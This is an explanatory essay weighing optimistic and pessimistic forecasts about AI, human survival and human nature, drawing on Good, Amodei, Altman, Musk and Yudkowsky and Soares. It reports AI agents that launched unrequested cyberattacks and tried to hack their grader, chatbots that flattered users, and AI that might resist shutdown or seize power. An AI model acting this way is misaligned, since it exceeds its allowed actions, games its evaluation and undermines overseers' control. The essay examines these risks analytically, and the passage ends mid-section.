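# Will AI secure human survival and improve human life, and does it matter whether human nature changes?

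## What is being claimed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as writing, planning, proving theorems or diagnosing disease. Some people who build and finance these systems expect them to protect humanity from extinction and greatly improve human life. Others expect AI to end humanity or displace it, and a few take both prospects seriously. The *optimistic thesis* is the claim that AI will ensure humanity's survival and improve human life.

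People on both sides often rely on a second, much older idea, the *fixed-nature claim* that people's basic motives and dispositions will stay the same whatever the technology. Some infer that humanity will cope with AI as it coped with earlier machines, and others that humanity will misuse AI as it misused those machines. Whether either inference is sound depends on what "human nature" means and on how much follows if it stays the same.

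### Basic terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The statistician I. J. Good was writing about the idea by 1965. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets a more concrete standard in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he calls "powerful AI". This is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

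*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. A misaligned system need not be hostile to anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that extra resources or continued operation can help a system reach almost any objective, so a system with a badly specified objective might act to secure them. Alignment does not guarantee safety either, because a perfectly aligned system does what its user wants, and the user may want something terrible.

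*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of control over its future, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, but not if people can later reverse it.

### The optimistic thesis in parts

"Survival" can refer to the people now alive, to the species, or to human control over the future. Someone who hopes that AI will slow ageing soon enough to help them is thinking of individuals. The species can outlive everyone now alive, as it has outlived every earlier generation.

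Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three ways the larger kinds of survival could fail. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain alive and prosperous.

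Extinction and disempowerment need different arguments. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations, living in very different conditions, would all fail to adapt. A regional war or a financial collapse would not be enough to kill everyone. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, if people handed one consequential decision after another to AI systems until no working institution could take the decisions back. But as long as people can still overrule or replace the systems, they have delegated power without losing it.

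Humanity must survive to control its own affairs, but it could survive without controlling them. A forecaster who gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the century can therefore give it at most a 90% chance of surviving in control, and may give it much less.

"Improvement" also covers several different things. Amodei lists five areas in which he hopes for large gains: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Longer lives and higher incomes are fairly easy to measure. Knowledge is harder to measure, because a civilisation can have an answer that hardly any of its members understand. Moral conduct is separate, since a cure for cancer makes people healthier without making them kinder or more honest. It also matters whose lives improve, because an average can rise while many people lose.

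A doctor could expect AI to defeat most infectious disease and most cancers within thirty years, and also expect that by then companies and governments will have handed so many decisions to AI systems that no electorate could reclaim them. She would accept the optimistic thesis about health and human survival but reject it about control. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, she would be predicting an existential catastrophe, even though her patients might be happy with their treatment throughout.

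The word "ensure" can mean to make certain, to make likely, or only to make possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called his 2023 article on the subject "Why AI Will Save the World". His firm's website summarizes a conversation about the article, Andreessen and Casado's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), by saying that AI "won't destroy the world" and "may save it", which rules out catastrophe but presents rescue only as a possibility.

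Amodei's claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* is conditional. He sketches the world that might follow "if everything goes right", and calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes AI as a turbulent and inevitable rite of passage that will test the species, which suggests that success is not certain. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a report on the essay, Amodei insists he is optimistic that humanity will get through. He seems to think that a good outcome is likely but that nobody has secured it yet.

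The three readings call for very different evidence. Showing that AI makes a good future possible takes only one coherent story that breaks no known limits. Showing that AI makes a good future likely requires weighing that story against the bad ones. Certainty would require closing every route to catastrophe and keeping them all closed, because even a small hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per year or per century, given that none has happened yet) adds up over time if it never falls. "Ensure" also implies a comparison with a world with less AI, since AI did not secure humanity's survival if humanity would have survived anyway.

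The thesis combines three claims, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the human species has a 90% chance of surviving, an 80% chance of keeping control if it survives, and an 80% chance of living better if it does both. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. A person can therefore be confident about each claim and still have serious doubts about the whole thesis.

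### Lincoln's remark

A well-known statement of the fixed-nature claim comes from a speech about free government. On 10 November 1864, two days after winning re-election during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln read his short *Remarks in Response to a Serenade* from a White House window to a crowd that had come to celebrate. He took up the old worry of whether a state that is not too strong for its people's liberties can be strong enough to survive an emergency. The election had tested this, because it set the Union's supporters against one another while the war went on.

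Lincoln thought the quarrelling was to be expected. He called it "human-nature practically applied to the facts of the case" and said that the same thing must recur in similar cases. "Human-nature will not change," he said, and any future national trial would have people as weak and as strong, as silly and as wise, as bad and as good as those of his own day.

He expected the same kinds of people to face such trials again, so he wanted his listeners to learn from the events of the war and not treat any of them as wrongs to avenge. Later in the speech he called on everyone to reunite in a common effort to save the country, and asked his supporters to show the same spirit towards those who had differed with him.

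In the next paragraph, which matters even more for how others might use the remark, Lincoln said the election had also done good because it had shown that a people's government could hold a national election during a great civil war. He added that the world had not known this was possible. Within a few sentences, then, he asserted that human nature is constant and that it had just produced something new. He rightly saw no contradiction between these claims.

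### What "human nature" might mean

Lincoln did not define "human nature", and philosophers have long disagreed about what it means. Shapiro (1998) notes in *Human nature* that one of the main debates in political thought is between those who see human nature as malleable and those who see it as a constraint. People have to say what human nature is before they can settle whether it changes.

In the oldest sense still in use, human nature is an essence, a set of properties that every human has and that together make a creature human. Suggested properties include reason, morality, humour and the knowledge of death. Descartes proposed language. He thought a machine might utter words but could never arrange them into a fitting answer to whatever someone said to it, as even the dullest people can. AI chatbots now do this, so the ability to give a fitting answer no longer sets humans apart from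 machines.

The philosopher of biology David Hull raised a deeper objection in 1986. He argued that a biological species has no essence of the kind a chemical element has. Anything whose atoms have 79 protons is gold, wherever it comes from, but an animal belongs to a species by descent, through its place on a branch of the evolutionary tree. The members of a species also vary, because without variation there would be no evolution. People who are born without a limb or never acquire language are still human. Hull allowed that all members of a species might share a trait found in no other species, but he regarded this as rare, temporary and a matter of luck. He also rejected defining a species by a cluster of typical traits, because biologists can use such clusters to divide organisms up in indefinitely many ways.

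*Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer, 2014) sorts the responses to this Darwinian challenge into three groups. Some philosophers defend essences anyway, some would drop the concept of human nature, and some revise it.

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Edouard Machery (2008) revises the concept of human nature. He accepts that Hull's argument rules out a human essence, but argues that it doesn't affect another notion, on which human nature is "the set of properties that humans tend to possess" because of how their species evolved. These properties include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and the fear of sudden noises. Machery compares this notion to the description of a species in a birdwatcher's field guide. Some people may lack a listed trait without being defective, and other animals may share it. Some very common traits are excluded, such as the belief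 that water is wet, which people learn from experience and which has no evolutionary history of its own.

Machery says explicitly that human nature, in this sense, might change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* reports his example of dark skin, which he thinks stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when skin colour became varied. The entry also reports objections to his approach, that a list of common traits may explain very little and that the line between what evolution produced and what people learn is hard to draw in a species that depends so heavily on learning.

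On a third reading, human nature is a stable set of motives whose expression depends on circumstances. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides defend a strong version, in which nearly all humans, however differently they behave, share a deep psychological structure adapted to life in the Pleistocene (the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago). Their critics answer that natural selection need not give every member of a group the same psychology, and that human minds have probably kept evolving since then. A weaker version does not depend on this theory. In the eighteenth century, David Hume listed selfishness, prejudice and valuing the near future over the distant one as features of human nature, and readers still recognise them.

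This third reading is the closest to what Lincoln said, since he spoke of human nature applied to the facts of a case. It is also the reading that makes the fixed-nature claim matter for AI. An essence would be fixed, but we could predict little from it about how people will behave when they have powerful AI. Machery's list includes many traits that are irrelevant to that question, such as walking upright.

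Some definitions of human nature settle in advance whether it can change. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz define it as everything that shapes human development, including people's surroundings, and accept that it can differ radically from one period to another. A technology that changes how children grow up therefore changes human nature in their sense, and the claim that human nature is fixed is false almost by definition. Someone who agrees with them about the facts could still hold that people will keep wanting status, safety and affection.

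### Fixed motives, behaviour and outcomes

Suppose that the motives really are fixed. It does not follow that behaviour is. What people do depends on their motives and on their circumstances together, and what happens to a society depends in turn on what everyone does and on the tools and institutions they do it with. In schematic form:

conduct = *f*(motives, circumstances)

outcome = *g*(everyone's conduct, tools, institutions)

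People's conduct can change even if the motives in the first line stay the same, and the outcome in the second line can change even if conduct does not.

Smallpox illustrates the first of these. Parents in both 1700 and 1900 wanted to protect their children from it, but in 1700 they kept them away from the sick and in 1900 they had them vaccinated. The disease eventually disappeared without any change in that motive. A man who lashes out when someone insults him illustrates the second. He may break a nose with his fists, but with a gun he may kill several people, even though his motive and impulse are the same.

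The claim that human nature is fixed therefore cannot settle by itself whether humanity survives AI. Even if people will always want the same things, concluding that events will turn out as they always have also requires assuming that the relevant circumstances and tools will stay much the same. Because AI is so new, that assumption needs the most support.

The claim is also only about people. Human motives directly affect whether people deliberately misuse AI, whether organisations are careless, and whether rivals rush systems into use to get ahead of one another. They have much less effect on whether a system pursues a mistaken objective despite its makers' best efforts.

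## Arguments that AI will protect and improve humanity

The statistician I. J. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." More recent optimists usually claim less. They argue that AI will defend people against particular dangers, speed up medicine, have no urge to dominate anyone, or make everyone rich. None of these arguments alone would show that AI will both protect and improve humanity.

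### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had worked beside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped Britain read German military messages. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, links this experience to Good's later views. A machine had helped save the world in the 1940s, and by the 1960s Good thought people needed better thinking than their own to deal with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war.

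Good's opening sentence makes the machine necessary for survival but not sufficient, so someone can agree with it and still doubt that humanity will be safe with the machine. The word "early" also sets a time limit. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from 1962, Good had guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. Humanity survived 1978 and the rest of the Cold War without it, so the sentence was false if Good meant that people had only a couple of decades. It could still be true over a longer period, but then it gives much less reason to hurry.

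Good's better-known argument is about what would happen once the machine existed:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
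5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

It is fairly plausible that the machine could improve on itself, because people will have managed to build it and by definition it will be better than any of them at designing machines. But an explosion also requires that the improvements do not shrink too fast. If each redesign makes the machine 50% more capable, ten redesigns make it about 58 times as capable. If the first redesign adds 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, no number of redesigns will take it past about 2.4 times its original ability. Good's definition is compatible with both patterns.

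The proviso about docility matters most for survival, and Barrat notes that people who quote the argument often leave it out. If people need the machine to tell them how to control it, they have to trust it before they can control it. They could check its advice, but this gets harder as its reasoning surpasses theirs. Later machines would also have to be docile. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all of them, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

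As early as 1959, Good said in a lecture that handing technology over to the machines might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes the lecture in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

Good became much gloomier late in life. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good quoted his opening sentence from 1965 and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

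Good gave only a one-line reason for this suspicion, so it shouldn't carry much weight just because it was his. But the reason is a good one, and it doesn't require rejecting any step of the 1965 argument. If several countries are racing to build the machine, the winner may be whichever spends the least time making sure it is docile.

### AI as protector

In 1962, Good imagined machines that would make major medical advances every month and give useful political and economic advice. He thought that if the first two were built in America and Russia, they might hold a summit conference and decide to merge, which would be "a possible route to world government".

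Present-day versions of the argument start with dangers that humanity handles badly, such as new diseases and wars. AI could notice these dangers sooner than people do and respond faster. If it also creates less danger than it removes, humanity is more likely to survive with AI than without it. This argument supports the survival part of the thesis, and it could succeed even if AI did not improve ordinary life.

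Pandemics probably provide the strongest argument that AI will protect humanity. An AI system might spot an unfamiliar virus in hospital or sewage samples, design a vaccine within days, and help plan the trials. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks they arguably should have taken about two. If cases doubled every month and nothing else slowed the outbreak, a seven-month delay would mean 128 times as many cases. Factories would still have to make the vaccine and people would still have to agree to take it, but saving even part of that time would be very valuable.

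Unlike a natural virus, however, a person who wants to start a pandemic can study the defences against it, and may also have AI. The knowledge that helps a researcher predict which mutations a vaccine must cover could help an attacker choose mutations that it does not cover. So AI gives the clearest benefit against natural threats, which humanity has already survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Against deliberate attacks, the benefit depends on whether AI helps defenders or attackers more, which may differ from one weapon to another.

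War is harder still, because wars don't usually start for lack of good advice. Two governments that want the same territory may fight even if both have excellent AI advisers. Good joked that the machines' suggestions would have to come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", so he seems to have foreseen that getting people to accept the advice would be a problem.

A more recent version of the argument is that AI will protect people from other AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This may well be true, and it is a good reason for careful people to build defensive systems if dangerous ones are coming anyway. But this does not show that AI makes humanity safer overall, since without AI nobody would need that defence.

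The argument that AI will protect humanity depends on how much danger AI removes and how much it adds. Nick Bostrom raises the same issue when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

### AI as accelerator of science and medicine

The most detailed optimistic argument is about biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei observes that a few discoveries, mostly new ways of measuring or altering living things, drive much of the progress in the field. The gene-editing method CRISPR is one example. He guesses that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that these account for more than half of all progress. He argues that AI could make them at least ten times as often. Since most other advances in medicine follow from them, AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed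 21st century".

Amodei gives two reasons to think that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Since many discoveries do not depend on one another, a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

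He doesn't think intelligence can remove every obstacle. He lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world (cells take time to grow, for example), missing data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

A simple formula shows why this matters. If a project involves *W* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up the thinking by a factor of *k*, then the project takes

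*T* = *W*/*k* + *E*

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, eight for thinking and planning and two for waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. AI that did the thinking and planning a hundred times faster would cut the total to a little over two years, roughly a fivefold gain. A tenfold gain is possible only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. Amodei replies that researchers can run many projects at once, so many more treatments arrive even though each one still involves waiting. He adds that trials go faster when a drug works very well, because doctors don't need thousands of patients to detect a large effect. He allows that 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years might be possible, but is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year.

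His forecasts include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a fall of at least 95% in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says the list does not come from any rigorous method, and some of it goes beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Compressing a century of progress at the current rate into a shorter period would therefore still leave more cancer deaths than he predicts.

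The lifespan forecast has a similar weakness. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei describes another doubling, to 150, as "on trend". But much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, and reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges the difference, but argues that there is room for improvement because some turtles live for 200 years and some drugs lengthen the lives of rats. This evidence shows that long life is biologically possible for some animals, but not that AI could achieve it for people within a decade.

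These objections concern the size and speed of the gains. Even a fraction of those gains would make hundreds of millions of people better off, so I think medicine is the strongest part of the case that AI will improve human life.

The more serious objection is that the argument assumes that AI will be safe. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". This is a reasonable limit for an essay about benefits, but it means that his medical forecasts are not evidence that AI will be safe. They support the claims that lives will improve and that people now alive will live longer, but they offer little support for the claim that the species will survive and none for the claim that humans will stay in control.

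### AI without evolved drives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has long argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans want power and status because evolution favoured ancestors who wanted them. AI has no such history, and engineers choose its objectives. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any person without wanting to rule anyone. Marc Andreessen made much the same point in 2023. LeCun adds that if somebody did build a dangerous system, larger and better-funded groups could build systems to stop it. If he is right, humanity will survive and stay in control.

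A machine can do harm without ambition, although intelligence and ambition are different things. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, and answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. Such a missile can kill people even though it feels nothing. Engineers also have less control over objectives than LeCun's argument requires. They train a modern AI system by rewarding some results over others, and the system may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they intended.

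An incident in 2026 shows how this can happen. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

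The incident is weak evidence that AI would try to seize power, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that AI is safe because it has no survival instinct. Agents that sacrificed themselves for the group carried out the attacks without showing such an instinct.

LeCun's proposal that good systems should check bad ones depends on whether the good systems fail independently. Suppose each of three guard systems has a 10% chance of missing an attack. If they fail independently, all three will miss about one attack in a thousand. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten will get through, and the extra guards add nothing. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies that train their systems in similar ways may well produce guards with similar faults.

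Good was also less comfortable than LeCun with having many powerful machines. He eventually wanted only one, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. A single machine would avoid that conflict, but there would be no comparable machine to stop it if it went wrong.

### AI as a source of abundance

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published the best-known recent version of the abundance argument, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. He claims that intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress, and expects both to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. With these and good governance, he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". He concludes that people's lives can become vastly better.

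Altman describes two processes that would bring this about. AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, and machines build more machines. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres. As production became automatic, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity for more than 29,000 queries.

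Cheap intelligence would not make everything cheap. Only so many houses can have a view of a particular bay, and not everyone can have high status. It also matters who owns the machines. Workers today can bargain because employers need them, and they would lose that power if robots could do every job for less. They would then share in the abundance only if the owners were generous or governments could make the owners share.

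Altman recognises part of this problem. He proposes first solving alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He also expects people to adapt, and says they have an advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people". This version of the fixed-nature claim gives some reason to think that people will keep wanting human company and human work, but it doesn't show that they will keep political power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

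In *Elon Musk on AI*, a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk (2026) said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought the most likely outcome was an "age of amazing abundance" by 2036, in which anyone could have anything they could think of, but he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. He compared humans' position to that of chimpanzees, and said the gap between AI and humans would be far larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

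If that loss of control were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, however rich everyone became. Musk's forecast therefore supports the claim that AI will improve human life but contradicts the claim that humanity will control its future. The abundance would not be guaranteed either. Humans would be in the position of chimpanzees, which live well where humans choose to protect them but cannot enforce that protection.

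Musk offered little reassurance about survival either. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he replied only that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. He said he could see no way to stop AI's momentum. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his choice to be optimistic is convenient for him, since his companies make both AI and robots. His forecast could still be right, but his choice to be optimistic is not evidence for it.

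### The conditions that optimists attach

Most of these optimists say what has to go right. Good wanted docile machines, Altman wants alignment and wide access, and Musk assumes there will be no third world war. Amodei's conditions became much more demanding during 2026.

In January, Amodei recommended limited rules while people learned whether the evidence justified stronger ones. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that he then considered it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that his policies did not match the danger he described. It argued that it was risky to assume lawmakers could produce binding rules in less than a year, since California had taken almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT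 to pass a fairly light transparency law. By June, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In September, Amodei still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. One of his reasons was the swarm of OpenAI agents. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

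His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In 2024 he had expected this feedback to matter less than many people imagined. If he is right now, the fast timetable for medicine is more believable, but there is also less time to make the systems safe.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but it cannot carry out the other two steps alone. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

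The difficulty is the one that worried Good in 1998. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the leading companies increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. More than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework to control the pace. The response to Amodei's essay was encouraging. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the day it appeared, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. But agreeing in public is easy, and a company's commitment is tested only when slowing down would lose it customers.

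In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. This is a good reason to want outside enforcement, and Amodei's proposals do include a role for governments, but it doesn't weaken the case that slowing down would help.

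In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argued that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like those of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Anyone who accepts this still needs a reason to expect people who are competing with one another to make those choices.

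## Arguments that AI threatens survival, and doubts about both forecasts

Competition between companies and people who would misuse AI make it more dangerous, but some of the gloomiest forecasts would hold even if careful, well-meaning people built every system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a superintelligence to kill everyone because nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors think humanity could lose control gradually, without any machine attacking anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to absorb AI slowly, so they doubt both the pessimists and the optimists.

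### From training to conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding (quoted in a review on the legal site Lawfare). They don't think a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle, but MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, suggests that learning to build one could take several generations of researchers.

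The argument starts with how engineers make AI. They set up a network of billions of numbers rather than write rules for the AI to follow. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whatever direction improves the network's score on its training tasks. The engineers understand the procedure, but they don't know how the finished network produces its answers.

This matters because training rewards behaviour, and very different aims can produce the same behaviour. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a squirrel that hides nuts because its ancestors with that urge survived more winters. It knows nothing about genes and may not even know that the nuts will be food later. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to have offspring would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and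 the simple urge evolved long before a brain capable of that could have.

They think training gives AI similar urges. Companies rewarded chatbots for answers that people approved of. That training could equally teach a chatbot to help users or to get users to say it helped. Some chatbots ended up flattering people, including people losing touch with reality.

A substitute goal of this kind may do no harm until circumstances change. The human taste for sugar was a good guide to nutrition when the sweetest thing available was fruit. The taste has stayed much the same, but now that people can buy sweets, it leads them to eat badly. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect apply the distinction between fixed motives and changing conduct to AI. A system could behave well throughout training and then, with the same goals, behave very differently once it had the power to do new things.

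They also expect capable systems to be persistent, because finishing a long project requires finding ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn, although it feels nothing about pawns or its opponent. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training AI to be tenacious because a system that gives up on hard problems makes less money, and that if one company stopped at such a system, another would carry on.

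A persistent system with the wrong goal would come into conflict with people. MIRI describes several ways this could end in extinction. The system might take the energy and materials that people need to live, or kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Its factories might also multiply until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable, killing people as a side effect.

Engineers normally fix faults by finding them and retraining the system. MIRI argues that this works only while mistakes are survivable, and that with a superintelligence engineers would have to succeed on their first attempt. Testing it where it has no chance to take over can't show what it would do with a real one, just as watching someone play a board game can't show whether they would abuse great power.

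Most critics attack the claim about goals. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* calls the idea that AI will be seriously misaligned however people train it "barely justified". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection.

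Dog breeding differs from evolution as an analogy for AI training because a breeder has a purpose to check her results against. If she wants friendly dogs, she keeps the friendly puppies, and if some of the next litter bite, she doesn't breed from them. Most dogs do like people, so deliberate selection can produce something close to what the breeder wanted. But she can select only on behaviour, as engineers do, and no breeder has had to manage a dog cleverer than herself. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI's goals will be wholly alien, but a much weaker reason to trust a superintelligence that has them.

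### Why a superintelligence might not keep people

Yudkowsky and Soares reject two reasons to hope that an AI with strange goals would leave people alone: that people might be useful to it, and that sparing them might take almost no resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone. Some reply that a superintelligence would still value a variety of perspectives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could get more variety by designing many kinds of AI, which would also use less energy than people do.

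A more sophisticated hope rests on the law of comparative advantage, according to which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

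The law is correct, but it compares trading only with not trading, not with taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed, and many went to the slaughterhouse.

AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* gives a reason for more optimism. It argues that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning, but mainly don't because nobody can explain the jobs to them. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so people might stay useful even after losing power. The point about ants is fair, but being able to communicate isn't enough to make trade worthwhile. Horses understood their drivers well enough, and people still replaced them with machines.

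Sparing people would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Suppose it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap so that light could reach the Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault could give $77 to any stranger who asked, but he would need a reason beyond being able to afford it. A superintelligence would likewise need a reason to leave the gap.

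Keeping humans alive would take few resources, which also creates a difficulty for the pessimists. Yudkowsky himself notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so the whole human population needs roughly 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could therefore keep all of them alive with almost no sacrifice of its other goals. For everyone to die, training would have to leave it with no such concern, or with a concern too distorted to protect anyone.

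Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the second possibility in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*. People who want to preserve nature care more about pandas than giant earwigs, and with better technology they might well alter parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might be just as selective, and might breed people who never felt lonely or never cared for music. Humans would survive, but the AI's preferences would have changed their nature.

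### Power as a means to other ends

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that an AI would seek resources whatever its goal was. Suppose one AI aims to cure cancer, another to prove theorems and a third to keep a garden in bloom. Each would do better with more money and computing power. None could make progress after someone switched it off, and each would do worse, judged by its present goal, if someone replaced that goal. An AI could therefore resist shutdown without fearing death.

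The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but disputes what pessimists infer from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

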